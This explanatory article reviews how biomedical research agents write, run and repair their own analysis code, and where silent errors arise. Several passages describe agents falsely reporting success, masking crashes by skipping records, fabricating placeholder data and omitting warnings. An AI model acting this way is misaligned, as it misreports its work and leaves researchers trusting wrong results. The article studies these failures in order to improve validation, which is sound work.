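# Biomedical research agents that write, run and repair their own analysis code: reliability and validation

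## What these agents do and what can go wrong

Biomedical research agents are software that follows instructions in ordinary language to carry out parts of a research project, such as analysing gene measurements or simulating an outbreak. Many write their own analysis code, run it and read the output. If the program fails, they rewrite it and try again until it finishes. A biologist who cannot program can therefore get an analysis by describing it. But a program can finish and still give a wrong answer that looks much like a right one.

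### Model, agent and harness

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can write Python as readily as English because its developers trained it on very large collections of writing and code. By itself, it cannot open a file or run the code it writes. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes a structured request, separate software executes it, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before its next step.

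The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs its code, returns the output and enforces limits. An agent is a language model connected to tools through a harness, and it chooses each step based on the results of the last. People use "harness" loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for the software that scores models on a benchmark, so Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions. The system must keep up a loop of reasoning, action and observation during the task. It must give the model a way to perceive and alter something outside itself, and it must manage what enters the limited text the model can work with at once. It also needs at least one control that does not depend on whether the model follows instructions, such as a time limit or a check in ordinary code. Macedo includes this last condition because agents sometimes report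 a success that never happened. A few lines of code that look for the output file will catch this, while an instruction to be truthful may not.

A chatbot lacks the loop. When asked for a script that filters genetic variants, it returns text that a person then has to run and judge. A fixed pipeline runs by itself, but its developer set the sequence of steps in advance. To tell the difference in practice, *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) suggests giving the system the same input, disturbing an intermediate result (for example, by having one tool return an unexpected error), and checking whether the system changes course. In the paper's example, an alignment program rejects an index file, the lookup table it needs to search the genome, and the agent rebuilds the index and continues.

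Agents differ in how much of the code they write themselves. AutoBA, an agent for several kinds of molecular data, writes new code for each analysis. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026), the agent fills in a short configuration file, and tested library code runs the simulation. Corpas and colleagues would reserve the term "agentic genomics" for agents that draw on a library of validated operations, because newly written code varies between sessions and may contain subtle errors. But new code can also do things that no library offers. Gozzi and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration file cannot express every model and that the agent may write code when it has to.

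### Three kinds of work

Gene-set analysis looks for what a list of genes has in common. *Groups*, a paper on software for handling such lists, gives a typical case in which an experiment finds 200 genes whose activity rose or fell, and a biologist wants to know which processes, such as cell division, they point to. *paraORA*, a paper on a fast program for the standard test, describes the test's three inputs: the selected genes, a library of known gene sets, and a background list of the genes that could have been selected. The test counts how many selected genes fall in each known set and calculates the probability of an overlap at least that large arising by chance. With N genes in the background, K in the known set, n selected and k in the overlap, the probability is the sum of C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n) over every i from k upwards, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b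 things from a. The output is a ranked table of processes, often with a written interpretation. Biologists rely on it to make sense of an experiment and to choose what to study next.

Epidemic mapping starts from case records. Taiwan's health authorities publish dengue records that give each case's date of diagnosis, residence, place of infection, sex and age (*An Approach to Identifying Spatial Variability in Observed Infectious Disease Spread*). In *Autonomous Epidemic and Geographic Disaster Mapping*, Lin and Tseng (2025) used detailed prompts to have several language models write code that turns such data into dengue maps of Taiwan, then scored the code on accuracy, efficiency and the clarity of the maps. Disease-control agencies use these maps to decide when and where to act against mosquitoes. *Public Health Responses to and Challenges for the Control of Dengue Transmission* describes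 two forecasting models, one that gives a week's warning in southern Taiwan and one that gives sixteen weeks' warning in Singapore.

Epidemic modelling, the other half of this work, estimates what would happen under conditions the researcher specifies. Gozzi and colleagues asked an agent to compare vaccination strategies for an invented respiratory virus in Italy. The prompt supplied a basic reproduction number of about 2.5 (the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune), the lengths of the latent and infectious periods, a hospitalisation rate of 0.8% and a capacity of 55,000 beds. The agent returned peak bed occupancy, days over capacity, the share of the population infected, a figure and a paragraph of advice. In the run they report in full, hospital occupancy without vaccination peaked at roughly 95,000 beds and stayed over capacity for 33 days, while a fast rollout kept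 the peak below 3,500. *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that go from a prompt to a finished manuscript, with an average task success of 79% in the developers' own evaluation. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes code to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in 52 US jurisdictions. Dozens of expert teams make these forecasts each week for a hub that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates.

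An experimental protocol is a set of instructions for a laboratory procedure. A researcher supplies the aim and the available materials and instruments, and the agent returns written steps for a person, or code and plate layouts for a robot. Ahn describes Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical experiments and ran them on robotic equipment, and a later project in which GPT-5 designed plates for making protein without living cells. Robots at a remote laboratory run by the company Ginkgo prepared the plates, and the measured yields informed the next round of designs. People who depend on a protocol commit reagents and machine time to it, and sometimes risk their own safety. Ahn wants the tightest constraints on laboratory agents because their mistakes have effects outside the computer.

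### Loud, silent and benign errors

Outside biology, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built agents that simulate the motion of atoms. Their paper, *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sorts errors by how much damage they do and how easy they are to notice. A loud error is an obvious failure: a crash, an error message, a missing file, or a number too absurd to believe. A silent error lets the program run and produce plausible but wrong output. A benign error departs from the instructions without spoiling the result.

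Their example is the time step, the interval at which the program recalculates where every atom is. Suppose the researcher asks for 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the error is benign because the simulation takes longer but stays valid. At 3 femtoseconds, the error is silent because the run completes but its thermodynamic results are wrong. At 10, the simulation crashes at once. All three are the same kind of mistake, but the silent one does the most harm because only someone who reads the script would find it.

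Whether an error counts as silent can also depend on what the agent tells its user. Park and colleagues ran their full system 30 times on one task, the movement of lithium ions in a battery liquid. They counted 22 clean runs, 4 with benign errors, 4 with silent errors and none with loud errors. In four of the flawed runs, the simulation had fallen just short of a quality criterion and should have continued. The graders called the error benign in the three runs where the agent reported the unfinished figure with a warning, and silent in the fourth, where it left the warning out.

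Biomedical data can lead to silent errors in many ways. GRCh37 and GRCh38 are two versions of the human reference genome, and the same gene can have different position numbers in each. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may chain two tools that default to different versions, and so look up a variant at a position from the wrong one. The file still passes a format check, but its biological content is meaningless. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) trace the same mistake through alignment, annotation and figures into the draft manuscript, with no independent review along the way.

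Both papers present the genome mix-up as a hazard, and Corpas and colleagues also report an actual incident. An auditor gave an empty file to a drug-response module in ClawBio, a library of ready-made analyses for agents, and the module returned "all-normal" results with recommended dosages for 51 drugs. ClawBio's maintainers have since repaired it. When Corpas and colleagues tried empty and malformed files on the current release, the module stopped with an error message every time. The self-debugging loop, in which an agent revises its code until the program finishes, can turn a visible error back into a hidden one. If a bad revision stops the crash without fixing its cause, the researcher loses the only warning that something was wrong.

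These problems predate agents. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, screened 186 published articles and found that 95% of the analyses using the overlap test either lacked an appropriate background list or did not describe one. The choice of list can change the p-value substantially, yet the code runs equally well whichever list is used. For example, if 9 of 200 selected genes belong to a known set of 300, then against a background of 20,000 genes, chance predicts an overlap of 3 and the p-value is about 0.003. If the experiment could only have detected 10,000 genes, including the whole known set, chance predicts an overlap of 6 and the p-value is about 0.15.

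### Four questions about one result

Saying that an agent "works" can mean several things. Suppose an agent compares 30,000 cells from three patients and three healthy donors and reports that a gene is more active in the patients.

Did the code run? The harness can settle that from the exit status and the output file.

An agent's code may not do what the researcher asked. For example, it may reverse the comparison or use last month's sample sheet. To catch such errors, someone has to compare the script with the request or write criteria for a machine to check. Park and colleagues use yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the time step has the requested value.

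An agent can fulfil a request to the letter, such as one for "a comparison of patients and controls", and still use a method that is wrong for the data. Ang and colleagues give the standard case, in which the test treats every cell as an independent observation. Cells from one person resemble each other, so a study of 30,000 cells from six people has only six independent units, and a test based on 30,000 will greatly overstate the certainty of its result.

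Even if an agent uses the right statistical test, a conclusion drawn from three patients may not be true more generally, because those patients may be unusual. The conclusion has to be tested in another group of people or in a laboratory experiment, since checking the code cannot show whether it is true.

Ang and colleagues object to calling all such checks "validation". A system may execute code well and remain untested on biology, and an expert who finds an output plausible has not independently confirmed it. The Italian vaccination study illustrates how code can run while an important assumption remains untested. The framework of Gozzi and colleagues rejects out-of-range settings before anything runs, which helps ensure that the code runs and, in part, that it matches the request. The agent then advised investing in rollout speed first. Its "rapid" scenario vaccinated 1% of susceptible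 people a day, which in a country of 59.4 million means almost 600,000 on the first day. The simulation assumed that Italy could manage this. The agent's report did include the caveat that the advice depended on the assumed rates.

### Decisions taken during the run

In a fixed pipeline, people make the scientific choices before the program starts or after it stops, but an agent makes some of them during the run. Ang and colleagues list typical ones: an agent may substitute another tool when an installation fails, move a threshold when an output is empty, or emphasize a result because it looks biologically coherent. It may also change which samples pass a filter. Some of these changes begin as repairs. Correcting a file path is maintenance, but loosening a quality threshold so that the next step has input changes which data the study rests on, even though the harness handles both as edits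 to a text file.

Agents can make their own choices about an analysis even when nothing breaks. Gozzi and colleagues ran the vaccination study four times and deliberately left some quantities vague. All four runs used the same model structure, but they differed in the vaccination rates, the start date, the number of simulations and the strength of the school and workplace measures. The order of the strategies by vaccination rate stayed the same, but anyone who saw only one report could not tell how much of it came from the agent's own settings.

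Retries also raise the risk of false positives. If an agent keeps adjusting its analysis until a comparison is significant, a record of only the last version omits the earlier attempts. Corpas and colleagues imagine a researcher who has an agent try a dozen variants of an analysis and reports the most striking result. Twelve independent tests of effects that do not exist would yield at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. Variants run on the same dataset are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, though still above the 5% that a reader assumes.

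Ang and colleagues separate what an agent can do from what it has permission to decide. An agent with write access to a script can change the statistical model in it, but that access does not authorise it to alter the study's primary analysis. They propose stating the agent's authority separately for data, methods, parameters, statistics, execution, interpretation and reporting. In each area, the agent may have no authority, recommend actions, act with human approval, or act alone within a set policy. The same action can need different levels of authority depending on how its result is used. Trying several ways of grouping cells on a copy of the data is harmless if the agent keeps every version and labels it exploratory, but a person needs to approve the chosen grouping once it decides a claim about patients. In the laboratory, Ahn distinguishes an agent that proposes the next experimental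 condition from one that may buy reagents or operate equipment without review.

Published descriptions of agents seldom state clearly what the agent is allowed to decide. Ang and colleagues found that developers commonly reported that their agents ran analyses, interpreted results and reported them autonomously, but less consistently reported who controlled data selection, parameters and statistics. The papers may leave out controls that exist, but readers often cannot tell whether a person or the agent chose the threshold behind a finding.

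## How the write, run and repair loop works

Biomedical agents that write their own code share the self-debugging loop. They differ mainly in what triggers a revision and in whether anything checks the results when the code runs without crashing.

### The loop, step by step

A program that ends hands the operating system a number, its exit status, and by convention zero means that it met no error. While it runs, it can print text to two channels: standard output, meant for results, and standard error, meant for warnings and error messages. The exit status, the printed text and the files left on disk are what a harness can observe without knowing any biology. A typical loop uses them like this:

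1. Plan. Turn the request and the description of the data into a list of steps, each with a tool, its inputs and the files it should produce.
2. Write. Generate a script for the next step and set the attempt counter to 1.
3. Execute. Run the script under a time limit.
4. Capture. Save the exit status, the printed text and the list of new files.
5. Test. If the exit status is zero, the text contains no error and the expected files exist, accept the step. Return to 2 if any steps remain; otherwise stop and report success.
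6. Diagnose. Give the model the script and the error text, and ask for the likely cause.
7. Rewrite. Have the model revise the script, and add 1 to the counter.
8. Stop or repeat. If the counter has passed its limit, stop and report failure. Otherwise return to 3.

Everything after step 5 depends on that test, and the test concerns only the form of the output.

| Step | Signal available | Errors that produce no signal |
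|---|---|---|
| Plan | None, unless a person or another program reviews the plan | An unsuitable statistical test or tool, a wrong background list |
| Write | A syntax check | A reversed comparison, the wrong column |
| Execute | A crash or a time-out | Any mistake that still lets the script finish |
| Capture and test | Exit status, error text, missing or empty files | A full, well-formed file with wrong contents |
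| Diagnose | The same error on the next run | A wrong guess at the cause that happens to stop the crash |
| Rewrite | The difference between the old and new scripts, if anyone reads it | A changed filter, a dropped sample |
| Stop | A passed test or an exhausted counter | Everything the test does not cover |

*An AI Agent for Fully Automated Multi‐Omic Analyses* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of the loop in AutoBA. The user supplied gene-activity data from mouse pancreatic tissue, with two samples grown in low glucose and two in high glucose, and asked which genes differed. The agent planned to trim the sequences, align them to the mouse genome, count them per gene and compare the groups. Its script did not build the genome index that the alignment program, HISAT2, needs. The repair module identified the error and added the missing command. If the agent had swapped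 the labels of the two glucose groups, the comparison would still have run and steps 3 to 8 would not have detected the mistake, but every gene listed as more active would really have been less active.

### What sets off a revision in published agents

AutoBA has the simplest design. The user gives it the location of the data, a description of the data and a goal, and the model writes a plan and then a script for each step. The repair module checks standard output and standard error for errors, adds any it finds to the prompt, and has the model rewrite the code until it runs without errors. The prompt also includes a software blacklist, which by default contains several tools that often caused errors during testing. So the agent's choice of method depends partly on which tools install and run without problems.

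BioMaster (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. A plan agent looks up suitable workflows in a curated library and lists the steps. A task agent writes and runs the commands. A debug agent responds to non-zero exit codes, recognisable error patterns in the logs, and missing or empty outputs. In the developers' experiments, it had five tries per task. After each step, a check agent compares the output files with the plan, checking that they exist, are not empty, and have the right format and name. Su and colleagues state that the debug agent is not meant to handle malformed biological inputs or unexpected data distributions, and that subtle analytical or biological errors are outside the scope of the whole system.

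Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) built *Medea* to look for drug targets. They don't treat a clean run as proof of a sound analysis, because a comparison of gene activity that adjusts for the wrong patient characteristics will finish normally and carry its error into every later step. Before any code is written, Medea verifies that the cell types and settings named in the plan are available in the chosen datasets, in some cases by calling a checking function built into the tool. A model then inspects each script before the harness runs it with a ten-minute limit. A component named CodeDebugger handles crashes. After a successful run, AnalysisQualityChecker compares the code and its output with the user's instruction and the research plan, and can send the analysis back for revision.

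AnalysisQualityChecker is a model judge, a language model that grades or approves another model's work. It can detect that a script skipped a step in the plan. But it has no ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the agent, so a script that follows a mistaken plan can still pass the check.

*ggplotAgent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws scientific figures with the R plotting library ggplot2, adds a visual check to the repair loop. The system first repairs the script until it runs. A vision model then compares the finished figure with the request and sends a report to the debugging agent if the axes are swapped, the colours follow the wrong variable or the title is missing. The cycle ends when the script runs and the figure passes the visual check, or when the retries run out. The visual check catches errors that an exit status cannot reveal, but it cannot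 catch those that leave the figure looking normal, such as a volcano plot (a scatter plot of gene changes) missing a few hundred genes.

SpaCellAgent (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) infers the order in which cells develop from a single snapshot of their gene activity. Its loop has two evaluators. The code evaluator reads the logs and looks for the output files, and the biological evaluator, a language model, compares the result with existing biological knowledge. If the inferred path starts from a fully mature cell, the biological evaluator flags it and the planner changes the settings. When the script crashes, the system skips the biological check to save computation. This is sensible because there is nothing to check yet, but it means that the biological evaluator assesses only the version that runs after repair.

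Checking a result against textbook biology has a drawback that checking whether the code crashes does not. If an agent adjusts its settings until the trajectory matches the textbook, the match is no longer evidence that the trajectory is right, and the agent may discard a real exception. GeneAgent, a gene-set system that Corpas and colleagues mention, instead checks its own written claims against databases.

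### What changes when developers remove a part

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoBA on 40 tasks with and without its repair module, and bioinformatics experts reviewed the plans, code and results. Without repair, 36 plans were sound, 33 of those led to code that obtained and installed suitable tools, and 26 analyses succeeded from start to finish. With repair, 36 plans were sound, 35 led to such code, and 35 analyses succeeded.

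The gain from repair is large, and the published failure notes help to explain it. Without repair, ten analyses failed despite having a sound plan. Eight of these had problems with setting up or starting software: six failed during installation, one lacked a configuration file, and one started a tool with the wrong command. The other two involved misuse of a tool or its parameters, where a fix might alter the science.

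Repair did not change the number of sound plans. One of the four rejected plans used DESeq2, a program for comparing gene counts, on genome regions that another program had identified from protein-binding data. The experts judged DESeq2 unsuitable for those regions. In the other three plans, the agent had not found a correct pipeline.

Su and colleagues removed BioMaster's debug agent and ran four workflows five times each. In an RNA comparison, the complete system finished every run, while the version without the debug agent never reached the counting step. In a search for tumour mutations, the complete system completed the mutation-identification step in 80% of runs. Without the debug agent, 40% of runs completed the earlier alignment step and none identified a mutation. These percentages are rough because each is based on only five runs, and in another experiment in the same paper the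 complete system finished all twelve stages of a similar genome workflow in all five runs. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because the version without the debug agent failed so early.

Both tests concern repair after a visible failure. None of these evaluations tests the checkers in the same way, although the designs rely on them to catch everything else. Su and colleagues compared BioMaster with a single agent that had the same reference material. The single agent completed 24 of 49 tasks and BioMaster completed 47, but the single agent lacked separate planning, debug and check roles, so the comparison doesn't show how much checking alone contributed. Sui and colleagues switched off whole modules of Medea, so their results don't separate the effect of its quality checker from the effects of planning and code execution. For ggplotAgent, Wang, Yin and colleagues compared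 the complete system with a bare language model on 20 plotting tasks. All 20 of the agent's scripts ran, compared with 17 of the model's, and the agent's figures scored higher for success and finish. The agent's planning, repair loop and image check could each have contributed.

Completion rates also depend heavily on who measures them. AutoBA finished 35 of 40 tasks in its own developers' evaluation and 13 of 49 in the evaluation by BioMaster's developers. The tasks and underlying models differed, but in each case the developers of the winning system ran the comparison. In BioMaster's own score of 47 out of 49, a task counted as covered if any of up to five attempts succeeded, and Su and colleagues say this part of their study did not assess whether the results were accurate. They did compare a few outputs with manually built analyses and found close agreement, such as correlations above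 0.99 for maps of DNA folding.

### Does repair catch silent errors?

AutoBA's code repair module starts when it detects an error in the printed output and stops when the code runs, according to Zhou and colleagues. An analysis that runs at the first attempt therefore never reaches the module, even if it contains a silent error. The number of sound plans fits this reading, as it was 36 both with and without repair. In their review of agents for genomics, Corpas and colleagues write that the module "addresses the silent-failure problem" because the agent diagnoses and corrects its own code when execution fails, but silent errors do not make execution fail. Later in the review, they place the module at the "execution layer", where it resolves syntactic and runtime errors, which matches the design.

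The claim holds in one narrow case. AutoBA writes its scripts in bash, the command language of most scientific servers. By default, a bash script continues after a command fails, and its exit status is that of the last command. A trimming step can therefore fail, the next steps can run on an old or incomplete file, and the script can still return zero, which signals success. A harness that checked only the exit status would accept the result. AutoBA also reads the printed text, so it may detect the trimming program's error message. This is useful, but a failure that prints a message is silent only if nobody reads it.

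In a user study of BioMaster, Su and colleagues asked five people without bioinformatics training to carry out two single-cell analyses with the agent, then compared the results with an expert's. The groupings of cells agreed to a median of about 0.75 on measures where 1 means identical, and the lists of top genes overlapped by about 85%. The differences came mainly from settings, such as filtering thresholds and how finely to divide the cells, and seldom from failed execution, so a loop that responds only to error messages would have missed most of them. Some of the differences may be legitimate alternatives, but a biologist has to judge which ones.

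### How much further attempts help

Self-repair began as a technique for programming puzzles. These puzzles come with unit tests, small programs that run the candidate code on set inputs and compare its answers with the correct ones, so it is easy to know when to stop repairing the code.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models explain their own code, look at the results of running it, and revise it. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on two benchmarks that supplied unit tests. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries without such tests, accuracy rose by 2–3%, and by 9% on the hardest questions. Biomedical data analysis is closer to Spider, where a query can run without error but return the wrong rows, and the model has no correct answer to check them against.

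Later in 2023, Olausson, Inala and colleagues were more sceptical in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, taking into account the computation used for repairs. On that basis, the gains from repair were often modest, varied a good deal between sets of problems, and sometimes vanished. The researchers suspected that the gains were limited by the model's ability to identify what was wrong with its own code. The gains grew substantially when a stronger model provided the feedback, and in a small study with GPT-4, human feedback worked far better than the model's own.

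Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, measured the gains from each round of debugging with GPT-3.5. The earlier self-debugging method nearly stopped improving after two rounds. From the third round on, its curve resembled that of repeated sampling, in which the model keeps generating new solutions. Their own method, which gave the model step-by-step information from inside the running program, kept improving for longer. Even so, returns shrank. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, later reported that the fifteen attempts after the fifth added only 2.4% in total.

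Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, found that the gain from each successive attempt fell exponentially. By the third attempt, GPT-4 was gaining almost nothing, while a much smaller Qwen model was still gaining at the fifth. They suggest that a capable model fixes what it can early and leaves only problems it cannot solve. Based on these results, they limited repairs to five, as BioMaster does.

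Adnan and Kuhn then extended the measurement to 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They describe the effectiveness of attempt t as

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the starting effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts after which effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with λ at 1.33, an 80% loss takes 1.2 attempts, or 2 in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with λ at 0.46, it takes 3.5, or 4. Most of the models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

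They also tried a remedy in which the harness erased the conversation after the calculated number of attempts and gave the model the original problem again, within the same total of six attempts. The last column below shows the results of restarting when effectiveness had halved.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved after five repairs | Solved in six attempts with a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
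| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.9% | 100% | Not tested |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 83.5% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 72.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Codestral (22B) | 58.5% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.7% | 72.6% | 82.3% |

Restarts helped some models a great deal. Codestral's small loss and Phi-4's small gain each amount to one problem out of 164. The pattern fits Zhong, Wang and Shang's finding that once a model has been stuck for a few rounds, starting over works at least as well as another patch.

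These figures do not transfer directly to the agents of 2026. The newest model in the table, from February 2025, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve. GPT-4 had only 16 problems left after its first attempt, and the exponential curve fitted its results poorly. HumanEval can hardly measure decay in current models. A loop that has failed several times in the same way is probably still unlikely to succeed by continuing.

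A second difficulty is that a biomedical loop may have no tests of the answer, so a repair counts as successful once the crash goes away. A model that cannot fix the underlying error can still stop the crash by deleting the line that fails. Even where tests exist, as in programming puzzles, they check only the answers that somebody thought to test. *Blueprint2Code* (Mao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a program once it passes the example tests, and switches to the next-best of three plans after five failed repairs. It solved 88.4% of the problems in a standard set of basic Python tasks, but only 59.4% in an extended version with more demanding tests.

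### Repairs that stop the crash and spoil the analysis

Suppose a script reads gene counts for a list of patients and crashes on one damaged file. A model can make it run with five familiar lines of Python:

```
for patient in patients:
    try:
        counts.append(read_counts(patient))
    except Exception:
        continue
```

The last two lines tell the program to skip any patient whose file causes any error. The script now finishes without printing a message, however many files are damaged. Programmers have good reasons to write code like this, such as when a few unreadable web pages don't matter, but in a study of twelve patients every file matters. Adding a line that stops the program with an error message unless it has read all twelve files would make the problem visible again.

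Dropping failed records is most harmful when the failures are not random. For example, a dengue map might be built from 400 cases in one district and 200 in another. Records without coordinates crash the script, so the agent removes them. If a tenth of the first district's records and half of the second's lack coordinates, 360 and 100 remain. The first district now appears to have 3.6 times as many cases as the second, when the true ratio is 2, so the district with worse records looks safer than it is.

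An agent can also invent data while repairing code. If the same script then fails because the population table is missing, the agent might create a table with the right column names and 100,000 residents in every district. The map of cases per resident would then have the same pattern as a map of raw cases. BioMaster's check agent, as Su and colleagues describe it, would find a non-empty file with the expected name and format.

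Loosened filters are harder to judge, because the right value depends on the data. In single-cell work, researchers discard cells in which too large a share of the RNA comes from mitochondria, since this often means that the cell was dying. Sui and colleagues set this limit at 0%, 8%, 15%, 20% and 25% when preparing five disease datasets to test Medea. If an agent finds no cells left after filtering at 8% and raises the limit to 25%, it has chosen a value that experts do use in another dataset. The final script alone would not show that the agent chose the number to stop a crash. A reader would need the execution trace, which is the full record of what the agent wrote, ran, saw and changed.

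These four examples are invented. In the nearest documented case, Su and colleagues watched BioMaster run a gene-set analysis with an open model, GPT-oss-120B. The script was written for a list in which every gene had a numerical identifier from one database. The previous step had produced a mixture of numbers and gene names, some from mice and some from humans, so part of the list could not be matched. The workflow still went through all its steps, with its debug and check agents in place, and the developers judged that the scientific validity of the final output was compromised.

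They do not show how far the result moved, but the earlier overlap test gives an idea. In that example, 9 of 200 selected genes belonged to a known set, and the p-value was about 0.003 against a background of 20,000 genes. If 80 of the 200 fail to match, including 4 of the 9, the test counts 5 genes out of 120 and the p-value rises to about 0.035. A real signal then looks borderline, although the results table still appears complete.

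Agents can also misdiagnose errors. In a DNA-folding analysis run with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, an early step produced an empty or invalid file, and a later step crashed. The model first attributed the crash to missing software, and the failures spread through the following steps before it identified a missing or malformed file header. In another task, it repeatedly tried to install software from a repository that did not exist or was private, which wasted time but was at least a visible failure.

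Some agents are designed to make substitutions within the loop. When repeated debugging fails, BioMaster can switch to another compatible tool without replanning. If Medea finds that a dataset lacks the cell type in the plan, a model recommends alternatives that the tool supports. These are reasonable ways to keep a run going, but they may change what the researcher is measuring. Ang and colleagues include tool substitution among the decisions that need explicit authority. Substitutions do far less damage if they are stated in the report, not just recorded in the log.

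SpaCellAgent stores error fixes and successful code for use in later tasks. This saves work each time a good fix is reused, but it could also spread errors to later analyses if the evaluators missed a bad fix.

How often agents make harmful repairs is unknown. The evaluations of AutoBA, BioMaster, Medea and ggplotAgent count finished workflows or score final outputs. They do not distinguish repairs that fixed the cause of an error from those that only removed the error message.

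### When repair raises the share of wrong results

Even a loop that repairs most crashes correctly can make finished results less trustworthy on average. Suppose that, of 100 analyses, 50 give the right answer at the first attempt, 20 finish with a silent error and 30 crash. Without repair, the researcher receives 70 results, 20 of which (29%) are wrong.

If a repair loop gets all 30 crashed analyses to run, 18 correctly and 12 with a silent error, the researcher has 68 right answers instead of 50. But 32 of the 100 results are wrong, and none of them fails visibly. The last row of the table shows a better loop, which gets only 3 of the 30 repairs wrong.

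| | Right | Silently wrong | Visibly failed | Wrong share of finished results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50 | 20 | 30 | 29% |
| Repair, 12 of 30 wrong | 68 | 32 | 0 | 32% |
| Repair, 3 of 30 wrong | 77 | 23 | 0 | 23% |

The general condition is simple. Let F be the number of analyses that finish without repair and f the share of them that are wrong. Let R be the number that finish after repair and g the share of those that are wrong. The wrong share of all finished results is

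(f · F + g · R) / (F + R).

This is a weighted average of f and g, so it exceeds f exactly when g exceeds f. Repair therefore raises the share of wrong results when repaired runs are wrong more often than runs that finished the first time. In the example, f is 20 out of 70, so the break-even point is 8.6 wrong results among the 30 repaired runs. Eight would lower the share slightly, and nine would raise it. The number of wrong results, however, rises if even one repaired run is wrong, as in the better loop, where it goes from 20 to 23.

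g could be high, because analyses that crash may involve stranger data or rarer tools than those that run at once, and because the loop rewards any change that lets the script finish. But most of the failures that AutoBA's repair module faced were installation problems, and a missing package has no bearing on whether the statistics are right, so g could also be low. Repair added nine analyses to AutoBA's total, and all nine counted as successes after expert review. This suggests a low g for conventional tasks with standard tools, though nine is a small number and the test was the developers' own. Expert audits of agents' code have measured silent errors in finished analyses, but estimating g would require graders to score repaired and unrepaired runs separately.

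The loop also removes information about which results to check first. Without repair, the researcher knew which 30 analyses had hit errors. If the harness marks those 30 after repairing them, a reviewer who reads them first will find 12 of the 32 wrong results. If it does not mark them, the reviewer will have no reason to start with any particular analysis, and 30 picked at random will contain between 9 and 10 wrong results on average.

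## Gene-set analysis: checking claims against curated databases

Some agents, such as GenoMAS, write the code that turns raw measurements into a list of genes. GeneAgent, developed by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), starts from a finished list, names the biological process behind it and checks its own statements against curated databases. At either stage, a statistical mistake can make the result wrong without stopping the program.

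### How the background changes a p-value

The overlap test, also called over-representation analysis, takes its p-value from the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. This is the probability that a gene list of the same size, drawn at random without replacement from a background list, would share at least as many genes with the gene set as the observed list does. The analyst has to choose which genes go into the background list.

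In an invented example, an agent selects 100 genes, 5 of which belong to a pathway. The genome has 20,000 genes, 200 of them in the pathway. The experiment measured only 8,000 genes, but these include 180 of the pathway's 200 because the tissue uses that pathway heavily. The overlap expected by chance is 1 gene if the background is the whole genome and 2.25 if it is the measured genes.

| Pathway genes among the 100 | Probability, 20,000 genes in the background | Probability, 8,000 genes in the background |
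|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| 5 or more (the p-value) | 0.33% | 7.45% |

The first analysis gives p = 0.0033, which looks like a clear finding. The second gives p = 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both programs run without errors and write a well-formed table, so nothing triggers a self-debugging loop. Only the second analysis answers the researcher's question, because a gene that the experiment could not detect had no chance of being selected.

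Code can test against the wrong background genes because a single argument is missing. According to the protocol in *Enhancing Interpretation of Functional Enrichment Analysis Results with Advanced Network Visualizations*, the test uses all genes if the user supplies no background list. The web tool in *Functional mapping and annotation of genetic associations with FUMA* defaults to 19,283 protein-coding genes.

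Wijesooriya and colleagues used real data to measure how much the choice of background changes the results. In an experiment on liver cells, 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes passed the detection threshold. They ran the test once against all annotated genes and once against only the detected genes, then compared the two lists of significant sets. The lists had a Jaccard index of 0.44, meaning that 44% of the sets on either list were on both. Results were similar in six more datasets.

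A library also holds hundreds or thousands of known sets, and the program tests each one. Among 1,000 sets with no connection to the experiment, about three would have p-values of 0.0033 or lower by chance. Analysts therefore adjust the p-values to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. Only 119 of the 221 published analyses with a statistical test described such a correction.

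Rank-based enrichment avoids the cut-off that produces the list of 100. It ranks every detected gene by a score for how much its activity changed, then tests whether a pathway's genes sit nearer the top or bottom than expected by chance. The program estimates what to expect by chance by shuffling the sample labels or the genes many times. The detected genes serve as the background, so nobody has to supply one separately. An agent can still choose a poor ranking score or the wrong kind of shuffle, and more than half of the published rank-based analyses in the survey did not report those choices.

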